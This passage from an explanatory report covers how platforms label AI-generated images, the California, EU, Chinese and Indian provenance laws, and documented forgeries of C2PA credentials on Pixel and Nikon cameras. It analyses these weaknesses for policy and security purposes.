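The auditors left the generators' marks intact, so none of these audits tested whether labels can withstand an attack. An adversary could first strip the marks with the methods described in the previous section, or choose a tool that adds none. TikTok and X labelled neither of Luma's files, so avoiding a label there took no technical skill.

When platforms fail to label marked files, the cause therefore lies with the companies themselves. The generator may omit credentials, which leaves the platform nothing to verify. The platform may be unable to parse a rival's version of the specification, an engineering problem it can fix without anyone else's permission. Or it may read the credential and choose to keep the result for internal use. The audits record only whether a label appears, so they often cannot distinguish the last two causes.

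Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and "simply need the will to prioritize it". The strongest evidence for Quinn's view is that Meta and Google failed to label their own output in October 2025, which they could have done without a rival's cooperation. However, IPTC promotes the vocabulary involved, and "tomorrow" is optimistic for a company that has to sign new manifests for every copy of every upload. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, asked companies that faced real technical obstacles to name them, so that others could help.

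Posts that people encounter are a harder case than the auditors' files. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for sensitive subjects, with terms such as "war", "explosion" and "police", and for terms about AI itself, then judged a random sample of 500 posts by eye. Among the 400 posts from the sensitive-subject searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Of these, 14 (33%) had an AI label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with a displayed view count had a median of 160,000 views.

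That figure is about half the rate in the upload test, but nobody knows what marks the 43 files had when their creators posted them. Some creators may have used tools that add no marks, and others may have removed the marks or lost them in an editing program. The platforms may also have missed intact marks, as they did in the upload test. Labels were more common on deepfakes from the AI-related searches, whose creators had mentioned AI openly and so had less reason to hide it. That is consistent with some of the other creators removing marks, but creators who mention AI are also more likely to add a label themselves. The researchers counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs, so the sample may leave out the most convincing fakes.

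Outsiders cannot calculate a platform-wide rate from the audits or the companies' own reports. The European Union runs a public database where platforms must record their moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels on any of the four platforms. Almost all of Instagram's entries for synthetic media record removals or reduced visibility.

### Why a platform would label, and why it would hesitate

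The companies mostly explain their labels by saying that users want them. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that users "appreciate transparency" about the new technology. Instagram gave the same reason in December 2026. Labels also serve the companies' own purposes. TikTok lets users choose how much AI-generated content they see, which requires knowing which posts are AI-generated. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X's head of brand safety, whose work concerns advertisers, presented its new labels at an industry summit in November. Governments had also been asking for safeguards, and the companies could cite the marking scheme in response.

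However, labels may reduce the attention that platforms sell to advertisers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which posts with AI labels could draw less engagement, and they suggest that this discourages creators from disclosing. Google, Meta, TikTok and X also offer AI tools that produce this content, so they have some reason not to make its use look shameful. This motive is plausible, but the available evidence includes no internal document or whistleblower account showing that a company held back labels because of it.

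Complaints from creators are better documented. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) described people who avoid AI on principle but found the badge on their work anyway, which some of them regarded as a "scarlet letter". Such errors push a company towards caution because creators notice false labels and complain, while viewers who believe an unlabelled fake usually don't know there is anything to report. When Gao and colleagues reviewed the platforms' policies, only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal against a label on human-made work.

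This is a good reason to be careful with classifiers, which guess from a picture's appearance. It is a weaker reason to ignore a signed manifest, in which the generator's maker states that the content is synthetic. A manifest can still mislead if someone has made a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, as the first section described. YouTube makes roughly this distinction. In May 2026 it began using internal signals to label realistic AI videos instead of depending on creators to disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Creators can remove a label based on those signals but not one based on more reliable evidence.

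The change was visible in Rijsbosch and colleagues' data, where the share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply for those uploaded from July 2026. YouTube also moved the label for long videos from the description to directly below the player. The label's old position had been the main weakness of the only disclosure in the Washington Post's test.

### TikTok's promises and results

TikTok has made more public commitments than most of its rivals, so its record is a useful test of voluntary promises. In May 2024 it announced that it would read Content Credentials and label AI-generated content from other companies' tools (MacRumors, *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content*, 2024). About 17 months later, Indicator found that it was labelling only videos made with its own tool.

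In November 2025 TikTok (2025) said it would add invisible watermarks to "label content more reliably", and would keep reading Content Credentials and adding them to AI content made on its platform. The following July it moved from ordinary membership of C2PA to its Steering Committee, where it can influence the specification (C2PA, 2026). TikTok also promised an in-app guide to recognising AI content, and planned to test tools for finding accounts that use AI to post spam about politics, finance and health, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

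TikTok reported that it had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. The figure combines labels from credentials, watermarks and creators, and it has no denominator, so readers can't tell whether TikTok labelled 3 billion items out of 4 billion or out of 30 billion. The September test gives a rough rate of 10 labels from 17 files. It also supports one of the promises, since TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently attached its labels to downloaded files.

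David Evan Harris, who helped to write California's AI Transparency Act and has campaigned for legal requirements, told Indicator in March that its upload test results showed that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". TikTok and Instagram later improved, which partly answers his criticism. But the companies made their promises long before the results, and the European rules were in force by September, so it is impossible to tell from the test how much the companies would have improved without those rules.

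### Shifting the duty to the uploader

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also require creators to label realistic AI content, although in August 2026 Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not still images. X offers a label but does not require it. On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). The company conceded that its systems "may not always get this right" and said that creators could request a review.

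X is trying to reduce the same kind of error with labels that explain why its software flagged a post and how the creator seems to have used AI. Creators can then dispute a specific point, and X can use their answers to train the system. The company said it relies more on automated tagging because it is faster.

Instagram's penalty gives honest but careless creators a strong reason to add the label, but it deters deliberate deception much less because Instagram can punish only what it detects. A creator who forgets to label a ChatGPT picture with its manifest and watermark intact is easier to catch than one who used an unmarked tool or removed the marks before uploading.

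## Laws that require platforms to keep and show provenance data

American platforms have so far read provenance marks voluntarily, and auditors have repeatedly found marks that they missed. California will require large platforms to read them from 1 January 2027. The state's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, originally covered only companies that make AI generators. In October 2025 a second law, AB 853, added large platforms, websites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a later amendment, describes the result as a three-step plan: mark AI-generated content as fake, mark much genuine content as real, and display the marks prominently online. The marks achieve little without the third step, which only platforms can carry out.

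### The platform duties in AB 853

The duties apply to a "large online platform". The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), defines this as a public-facing social media platform, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine that shows people content made by others. It must have had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months, and the definition doesn't limit the count to Californians. Internet access providers and telecommunications services are exempt. An earlier draft also covered web browsers and advertising networks, but legislators removed them.

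Such a platform must detect provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", but the Act doesn't name any. Content Credentials almost certainly qualify, and IPTC's plain metadata field probably does too. Google's SynthID is less likely to qualify because it is one company's system, even though OpenAI now uses it, so platforms probably have no duty to look for it. The Act requires AI companies to embed a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and only an invisible watermark comes close to that. Yet platforms have to read only standardised marks, which at present are mostly metadata that is lost in a screenshot.

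The platform must also provide a user interface that discloses when provenance data "reliably indicates" that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or other recording device captured it. Users must be able to see, clearly and conspicuously, whether provenance data exists, which AI system or device produced the content, and whether any digital signatures are available. A draft required a label with these facts, but the enacted version doesn't mention one, so a platform could perhaps comply with an icon that opens a panel. A line at the bottom of a video's description, where YouTube put its disclosure in the Washington Post's test, would be harder to defend.

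Users must also be able to inspect all available *system provenance data*. This is information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user and that describes either the type of device or service that made the content or the content's authenticity. The platform can display the data directly, let users download a copy of the content with the data attached, or link to another site that displays it.

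A platform may not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures from content, as far as is technically feasible. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the credentials from the video.

For the ChatGPT picture of a flooded high street, this means the platform has to check the uploaded file for OpenAI's manifest, tell viewers that an OpenAI system made the picture, and let them open the record. It also must not discard the manifest when it makes compressed copies for the feed. If the uploader posts a screenshot of the picture instead, the file has no manifest, and the platform meets its duties by checking for one.

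### Model hosts, cameras and penalties

From the same day, a site that hosts AI models may not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't add the disclosures required of AI companies. The definition of these sites refers to downloading an AI system's code or weights "by a resident of the state", but an earlier draft said "available for use by a resident of the state", which is presumably what legislators meant. The rule doesn't cover a person who downloads a model and switches off the marking at home.

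The camera rules apply to devices, including phones and voice recorders, first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. Manufacturers must give users the option of a hidden disclosure that records the maker, the device's name and version, and the time and date. They must also embed disclosures by default. They have to comply only as far as the technology and the adopted standards allow. Older devices can stay as they are, just as older television sets could under the broadcast flag rules.

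Legislators also dropped a ban on software and services designed primarily to remove hidden disclosures. The Act therefore does not stop anyone from selling a program that deletes manifests, or from running one before uploading a picture.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, which the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can recover in a civil action. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI companies, platforms and device makers, but the daily rule does not list model hosts. A single fault that lasted a year would cost a platform about $1.8 million, which is little for a company the size of Meta. The law is unclear on whether a platform that strips a million manifests in one day commits one violation or a million, and this greatly affects how well the penalty deters violations.

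### What SB 1000 changed

The amending bill, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, according to CalMatters (2026). It changed what AI companies have to put into the files that platforms receive, but did not change the sections on platforms, hosts and cameras.

Its author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that the earlier laws were mismatched. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed adopted standards, but SB 942 had not required AI companies to use those standards, so a company could have obeyed the law with a mark that no platform had to read. Hidden disclosures must now be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". This addresses part of the format mismatch that IPTC found in March 2026, though two companies can still choose different standards.

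SB 1000 also removed the threshold of 1 million monthly users, so the marking rules now cover every generator that is publicly accessible in California. It dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure must now record whether the AI system created or altered the content, but companies need not mark a "minor modification" such as cropping, resizing, sharpening or a change of brightness. This makes it somewhat harder to discredit a genuine photograph by giving it a trivial AI edit. Someone could still do so with an edit that goes beyond the listed changes, such as removing a stranger from the background, because the photograph would then carry a truthful record that AI altered it.

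Companies must offer a free tool for checking their marks, and SB 1000 lets them limit access to it to counter demonstrable security risks or malicious use. That gives them some ability to defend against the oracle attacks that public detectors make possible. A company can also direct users to a compliant tool run by someone else, which should help small developers.

The exemptions also changed. The original Act exempted services that offered only non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences, but only the video game exemption remains. AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029, and a company that falsely claims this status faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 33 votes to 1, and the Assembly committee recorded no opponents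 in June.

### The European Union: marking without a duty to check

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark and that people can detect it as artificial. A *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human editor has reviewed.

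Platforms that only distribute other people's content fall into neither group. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that such companies are not liable under the Act, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but it does not require them to read each file's manifest.

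These duties began on 2 August 2026, with one postponement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The Commission and the member states had proposed a six-month delay and the European Parliament three months, and negotiators settled on four, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The same regulation moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. The whole of Article 50 now applies. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable marks in Luma's files in September, when the company may still have had time to comply.

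The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally requires signatories to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark in images, audio and video, because no single technique is currently good enough. They must also offer a free detector, try to preserve existing metadata when a user feeds a marked file into their AI system, prohibit customers from deliberately removing marks, and not sell or advertise tools for removing them. But the code acknowledges that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed", and it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata there.

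A company could therefore sign the code, mark every image from its own generator, and delete the metadata when people post those images on its social network. Slaughter and May, a law firm, concluded that the code offers "limited comfort" about how transparency would survive a fragmented online environment. The EU has stronger sanctions than California, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). But they don't apply to a platform that only carries the file.

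### China and India: checking content that has no mark

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require platforms to check for marks, as AB 853 does, and also cover content in which they find none. AI services must add visible or audible labels in many cases and must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata has no label but the uploader declares the content to be synthetic, the platform must say that it may be. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI generation, it must describe the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

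The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from providing tools for doing so. An AI service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records for at least six months, so it can probably identify who asked.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that offer tools for making synthetic content must label the results and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label the post if it is. A company that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic posts through can lose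 its protection from liability for what its users publish.

| | Who must mark | Who must check | Who may not remove marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI companies; camera makers from 2028 | Large platforms, from 1 January 2027 | Large platforms, knowingly and where feasible |
| European Union | AI companies; professional users must disclose deepfakes | No platform under Article 50 | Code signatories, in files their AI systems process; their customers, by contract |
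| China | AI services | Content platforms | Anyone acting maliciously |
| India | Services that offer AI tools | Large social media companies | Services that offer AI tools, which must also prevent removal by users |

### Regulating a platform and regulating a recorder

To make home recorders obey CGMS-A, a regulator would have had to reach every manufacturer, wait years while households replaced their old machines, and accept that some owners would modify the new ones. A platform checks uploads on its own servers, so when Instagram updates its checker, the new version can examine every later upload, and users can't keep using the old one.

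Platform rules are also easier to enforce, because a few companies handle most of what people see on social media, and an inspector can test them as the auditors did, by posting marked files and looking for labels. The rules have a firmer legal basis too. A court struck down the FCC's broadcast flag because no statute gave the agency that power over receivers, whereas California's legislature wrote the platform duties into law.

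The two kinds of mandate also affect different people. A recorder rule made equipment restrict its own owner, who therefore had a reason to defeat it. A platform rule requires a company to check uploaders' files for the benefit of viewers, and the company has mixed motives. A fine gives it a reason to check more carefully, though at $5,000 a day perhaps not a very strong one.

The 2005 bill on recorders gave no remedy to a viewer whose programme carried an unlawful restriction, and AB 853 similarly gives an uploader no right to challenge an incorrect mark. If someone uploads a genuine photograph with a misleading manifest, the platform has a legal reason to display the manifest, and the photographer has to rely on the platform's own appeals process, if it has one.

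Officials have had little time to enforce any of this. Nobody has been able to sue a platform under AB 853, because its duties for platforms have not started. The rules for AI companies began on 2 August 2026, and Senator Josh Becker's office acknowledged in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that websites and social media would look much the same. Eight weeks later, SB 1000 barred courts from continuing any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended Act allows. In the EU, authorities could not penalise older generators for unmarked output until 2 December.

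### Where the duties run out

The word "knowingly" gives platforms a possible defence. A company whose software drops all metadata during compression might argue that it did not knowingly strip any particular credential. The duty to detect provenance data weakens that argument, because a platform that checks every upload for a manifest will know which files had one. The argument is stronger if the phone app compresses the picture before sending it, so that the server never sees the manifest. But the company also wrote the app, and an audit documenting the loss would make it hard to claim ignorance afterwards. An earlier draft banned stripping without either qualification.

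The "feasible" exception is narrower than it may seem. In the platform section, it applies only to the ban on stripping provenance data, not to the duties to detect and disclose it. A platform could object that compression invalidates the original manifest, but it can sign a new one for each copy, and TikTok already adds its own to downloaded files. The Act also refers to technical feasibility without mentioning cost, whereas Article 50 expressly allows providers to consider "the costs of implementation".

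The Act's coverage of private messaging is limited to services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once, which excludes apps that allow only small groups. It is unclear whether the term "public-facing" in the definition also limits which messaging services count. If a covered service uses end-to-end encryption, its servers cannot read the files, so the app on each recipient's phone would have to check them. The check would then run on the user's own equipment, as it did with recorders. This matters less for messaging because most recipients want an accurate result, but a group that knowingly shares fakes could use a modified app.

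Small sites have no duties. If someone posts a fake to a forum with 1.5 million monthly users and another person copies it to a large platform as a screenshot, the screenshot won't carry the manifest. The Act doesn't exempt foreign companies, but a California court will struggle to collect money from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The EU's rules extend to foreign deployers who post deepfakes on the globally accessible internet, but not to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, who will include some makers of political fakes.

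The largest gap is content that arrives unmarked. California requires platforms to report the provenance data they find, but not to investigate when there is none. The law therefore treats an AI-generated picture with no manifest like an ordinary photograph, whether someone removed the manifest or the tool never added one. China and India try to close this gap by making platforms look for other evidence, but platforms then have to rely on classifiers, which sometimes mislabel content made without AI. The risk of losing legal protection also gives companies in India a reason to label too much. China's wording for suspected cases at least lets a platform indicate that it is unsure.

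### Arguments over the mandate

Supporters of a mandate argue that voluntary labelling fell short, and the audits support this, since platforms missed many marked files long after several had promised to read the marks. Results then improved without any US law in force, so a mandate may not have been the only remedy. AB 853 would make many of the misses that auditors documented unlawful, but it would do much less to stop a determined faker.

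Young and colleagues at Microsoft warn that platforms may end up displaying insecure metadata. AB 853 requires them to read data that follows a standard, and a standard need not involve a signature. Anyone can edit plain metadata, and a platform that repeats a false entry in an official-looking panel makes it more believable. The Act's wording partly addresses this, because the prominent disclosure covers only data that "reliably indicates" where the content came from. A platform could therefore reserve that disclosure for signed records and show unsigned fields only on the inspection page, with a warning. But the Act doesn't define "reliably", and a company worried about daily penalties may prefer to show everything. The European code addresses the problem by requiring signatories to sign their metadata.

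WITNESS, the human-rights organisation, is concerned that credentials can identify journalists. A photographer covering a protest may need viewers to trust a picture without letting the police discover who took it. The California rules offer some protection. Cameras do not have to record the user's name, users must have a choice about the disclosure, and the ban on stripping covers only data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. SB 1000 also stops AI companies' verification tools from revealing people's personal information without their consent.

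The protection is weaker for signatures. The Act defines a digital signature as a method that "identifies the user or entity" vouching for the information, and it forbids platforms from knowingly stripping one. If a photographer personally signs a picture and later asks a platform to remove the signature, the platform could break the law by agreeing. Legislators dropped three safeguards that appeared in drafts of AB 853. These would have barred platforms from retaining personal provenance data, required cameras to tell first-time users about the settings, and required an indicator whenever a camera app was adding provenance data. Because disclosure is on by default, a photographer who has never heard of the setting will publish the device's model and the exact time of every picture. California's Act permits photographers to turn the setting off or delete the data before uploading, but then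 nobody can use the metadata to tell the picture from an unmarked fake.

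## Marking and checking on hardware the user controls

When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's servers add the watermark and the manifest before the user receives the file. The user can try to strip them afterwards but can't stop OpenAI from adding them. People who run a generator on their own computers have more control. Some developers publish *open-weight models*. Anyone can download the weights, the trained numbers that make such a model work, and generate pictures without contacting a company's server.

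### Generators without a marking step

SynthID's encoder changes a picture after the model has finished it. If an open-weight model comes with a marking program that works the same way, the user can delete the line of code that starts it and get the same pictures without the mark. A checker can sometimes recover a stripped manifest, but not if the picture never had a mark. California's rule for sites that host models may make unmarked generators harder to find, but it doesn't affect the copies people already have.

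Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to be unmarked. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, pointed out that Google's public detector finds only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. It would therefore not recognise an unmarked fake made on someone's home computer.

Developers can instead train a model so that everything it makes contains the mark, which leaves no separate step to delete. But the user has the weights and can train them further. People often do this for harmless reasons, such as teaching the model a drawing style. If the new examples contain no mark, the extra training may gradually remove it, and someone who wants to erase the mark can choose examples for that purpose. A built-in mark would be secure only if erasing it also spoiled the pictures. Even then, the user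 could switch to an older model, or to one whose developer never added a mark.

Classifiers are therefore the main defence against fakes from these models. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own classifiers might be about 95% accurate, provided that they were trained on the generator's output and nobody has altered the file to evade detection. For off-the-shelf classifiers, they cite research that found a precision below 70% on difficult test images, meaning that more than 30% of the images flagged as AI-generated were real. A person who runs a model at home can also modify it until its pictures no longer resemble the ones a classifier was trained on. Young and colleagues add that improving a classifier makes its remaining errors more harmful, because people trust it more.

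### Signing on a server and signing on a laptop

If anyone can make an unmarked fake, a marker that identifies photographs as genuine becomes more useful, and forgers have more to gain by faking it. How hard it is to forge a Content Credential depends on who controls the program that writes the manifest and the key that signs it.

Companies such as OpenAI sign manifests on their own servers. Young and colleagues consider this very secure, mainly because the service's administrators want it to work properly. On a laptop, the owner is the administrator and can install a program that writes a false history into the manifest.

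Special hardware protects the key from theft, but it does much less to prevent misuse. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores private keys and signs data with them without releasing them, so the owner can't copy the key to another machine. But little stops an unauthorised program on the same machine from sending the module a false manifest to sign.

A checker will accept the resulting file, because a credential can be valid even if its statements are false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) mentions joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge this limit.

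Young and colleagues predict that signing on personal devices will leave some AI content without a manifest and some genuine content marked as synthetic. They worry that these errors will also damage the reputation of credentials signed on servers. Their conclusion suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services, but they are also frank about the weakness of PCs, most of which run Microsoft's Windows. They accept that signing only on servers would exclude some of the people who most need credible pictures, such as photographers in places where the internet is unreliable or cut off.

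### Enclaves, attestation and security levels

A *secure enclave* is a part of a device's hardware that runs its own small programs and keeps the main operating system from reading or changing them. If the program that writes the manifest runs in an enclave, the owner can't simply replace it. Young and colleagues think device makers could build this with existing technology, in addition to protected storage for the key.

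The enclave still signs a false statement if the owner's software sends it a generated picture and describes it as a photograph. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary signing software, which can confirm only that an application on a device received certain pixels, not that they came from the camera's sensor. Someone could even feed in a fake video stream through the hardware. The paper proposes encrypting the connection between the sensor and the device's main chip, and signing the picture in a protected area of that chip.

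Securing the inputs on a PC would be a large job. Young and colleagues suggest that developers would have to rebuild most applications, secure the connections from cameras and microphones, limit which programs may call the enclave, and perhaps forbid users from adding statements of their own. People expect to install any program they like on a PC, so they would also find these restrictions hard to accept.

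Phones are in a better position because their makers already restrict what the owner can do. Android and iOS can usually detect a *rooted* phone, one whose owner has taken full control of the operating system. They can also provide *attestation*, a report signed by the secure hardware of which software the device is running.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera app that supports Content Credentials. The phone's secure hardware creates a key pair and keeps the private key. It also produces a signed report that the phone started with the manufacturer's software and has a certain security update. Google's server checks the report and lets the app get a signing certificate only if the phone passes. If the owner has unlocked the phone by the official method to install different software, the report shows this and the server refuses. The owner of a DVD recorder could modify it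 without anyone knowing, but the phone's owner has to satisfy a remote company before the app can sign photos.

C2PA also grades products by how well they protect signing, and since version 2.3 of its specification a certificate can reflect the grade. Google's Pixel Camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA has defined so far. When Young and colleagues published their report in January 2026, C2PA had no guidance on how platforms should show these grades to viewers. Platforms might display the grades, hide them, or ignore credentials with a low grade. A viewer could see the same badge on a picture from a laptop as on one from a phone that had passed attestation.

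### An AI image signed by a Pixel phone

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) describes how its author defeated the highest grade. In August he published an AI-generated image whose credential identified it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also uploaded a video to YouTube, which told viewers that someone had "captured" it "with a camera". That notice disappeared the same day, apparently because Google removed it by hand, and Buchanan replaced the video with another.

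The signing key never left the phone's security chip. Buchanan had used a flaw to gain full control of the operating system, so he could make the chip sign whatever he chose. Attestation correctly showed that the phone had started with the proper software and had the expected security update, but it did not detect the compromise, which happened after startup.

Manufacturers can fix software flaws, and a certificate issuer can then require the update. Buchanan argues that this is too slow, since attackers had published working exploits for fully updated Pixel phones before Google had a fix. Governments and phone-forensics companies also collect flaws and keep them secret, and they are among the organisations people would least want forging evidence. Secure hardware is weaker still against an attacker who has the device in hand, and a maker often can't fix a hardware flaw in phones it has already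 sold.

Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is beyond realistic repair. He showed that forgery was possible at the highest grade, but not how many people could or would do it. Attestation still excludes an owner who merely unlocks a phone in the official way. But to a viewer, a forged credential from a compromised phone looks exactly like an honest one, so even a few capable forgers weaken the evidence in disputes that matter.

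### Nikon's revoked certificates

The Nikon Z6 III, a camera that received C2PA support in a software update, had a flaw that let a user get another camera's picture signed without taking control of the Z6 III. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Adam Horshack discovered the flaw in early September 2025 in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. He copied a file from a camera without C2PA support to the Z6 III's memory card and merged it with a black frame, and the Z6 III signed the result as its own photograph.

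Nikon suspended its authentication service on 5 September. Its notice did not identify the problem, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) said Horshack's discovery was almost certainly the reason. He then had the camera sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He had first converted the picture into Nikon's own file format for unprocessed photographs, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained.

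Nikon's software in the Z6 III applied a valid signature to material that had come from the memory card and had never passed through the camera's sensor, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography. The camera had the same gap as ordinary signing software, though it looked much more trustworthy than a laptop.

Nikon then said that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. An issuer revokes a certificate to announce that others should no longer trust it, but this has an effect only if the checker looks for the revocation. Photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their certificates too. A column in heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites went on accepting Horshack's forged images.

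Revocation is therefore also a marker that depends on the recipient to enforce it. Nikon could declare its certificates untrustworthy, but it didn't control the websites and apps that verified them, just as HBO could set "copy never" but didn't control viewers' recorders.

### The University of Maryland, Baltimore County analysis

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used the forged Nikon image in a wider study of C2PA, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Most of the team worked at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member came from the US National Security Agency. Months after Nikon had revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. C2PA had certified both tools as conforming, and neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

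The team traced part of this to the specification, which makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy. A checker that does look for revocation must query the issuer online about the particular certificate, which can tell the issuer that someone is examining a file signed with it. C2PA forbids the older method, in which the checker downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it locally. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the list would protect privacy better. Their objection is strong, because an issuer that gives everyone the same list learns very little about which files people are checking.

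They also found that someone can replace a credential's timestamp without detection. Since a camera's clock may be wrong, an outside service called a timestamp authority can confirm when it saw a signature. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can swap in another and checkers will display the new date without a warning. If the timestamp authority is honest, the substitute can only be later than the signature, so this method would make an old photograph seem newer, for example by presenting last year's flood as this week's.

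A third weakness involves *exclusion ranges*, which are parts of a file that the signer leaves out of the hash. C2PA allows them so that, for example, a photographer can later delete a picture's location without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put location data in such a range. The researchers changed the location in one of its pictures, and a certified checker displayed the false location without detecting the change. They propose extra signatures as a safer way to allow deletions.

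In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published on 2 October, Buchanan (2026) showed that exclusions could still be exploited. He published a picture of the winning EuroMillions lottery numbers for 28 August, with a timestamp from several hours before the draw. He assumed that the timestamp authority was working correctly and exploited the excluded parts of the file. He admitted that the picture was an obvious fake, but a court or newsroom might consult this kind of credential to establish a date.

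The team also found problems that affect honest users. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team blames such failures partly on expired certificates, and notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Different checkers also gave conflicting results on whether some images were valid and whether AI had made them. C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products, relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine their code.

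Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and that people should not yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They added three of the five goals they tested. Those additions are sensible, but C2PA claims only that a checker can detect changes to the signed record and to the parts of the file that the hash covers, and its security notes describe a similar aim. Their point about revocation applies to C2PA's own goals too, because if a checker accepts a key that an attacker is known to have misused, the attacker can change both the picture and the record and sign them again.

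The study shows that these failures can happen but gives less evidence of how often they do, because it relies on a mathematical analysis of the protocol and on individual examples. Golaszewski and colleagues say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted several of the study's recommendations. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. For platforms in California, the findings bear on which credentials "reliably indicate" that a camera took a picture, since a certified checker may accept a credential that its issuer has withdrawn.

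### Photographing a screen

In September, Apple (2026) published a design that moves signing into the camera sensor. Its Reference Image mode, which the owner has to switch on, is available on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor signs the unprocessed pixels immediately after capture, so the operating system receives them already signed and can't substitute others without detection. The iPhone's secure enclave separately signs a few details from outside the sensor, such as the focal length.

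Apple also limits how early or late a false date can be. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple's server about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking the picture, it requests another, so the capture must fall between the two. If the photographer wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Apple can revoke a fraudulent picture without revealing who took it.

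This would block Horshack's and Buchanan's methods, because both got the device to sign pixels that had not come directly from its sensor. Before Apple announced the system, Buchanan wrote that it might push attackers towards photographing screens instead.

To do that, a forger generates a picture of an explosion, displays it on a good monitor in a dark room, and photographs the monitor with the new iPhone. The phone is unmodified and the signatures are genuine. The credential is accurate about the capture, because light in the pattern of an explosion reached the sensor at the recorded time, but the viewer wrongly concludes that the explosion happened. The forger uses the analogue hole, which people used to copy films without their restricting markers, to gain a marker that vouches for the picture.

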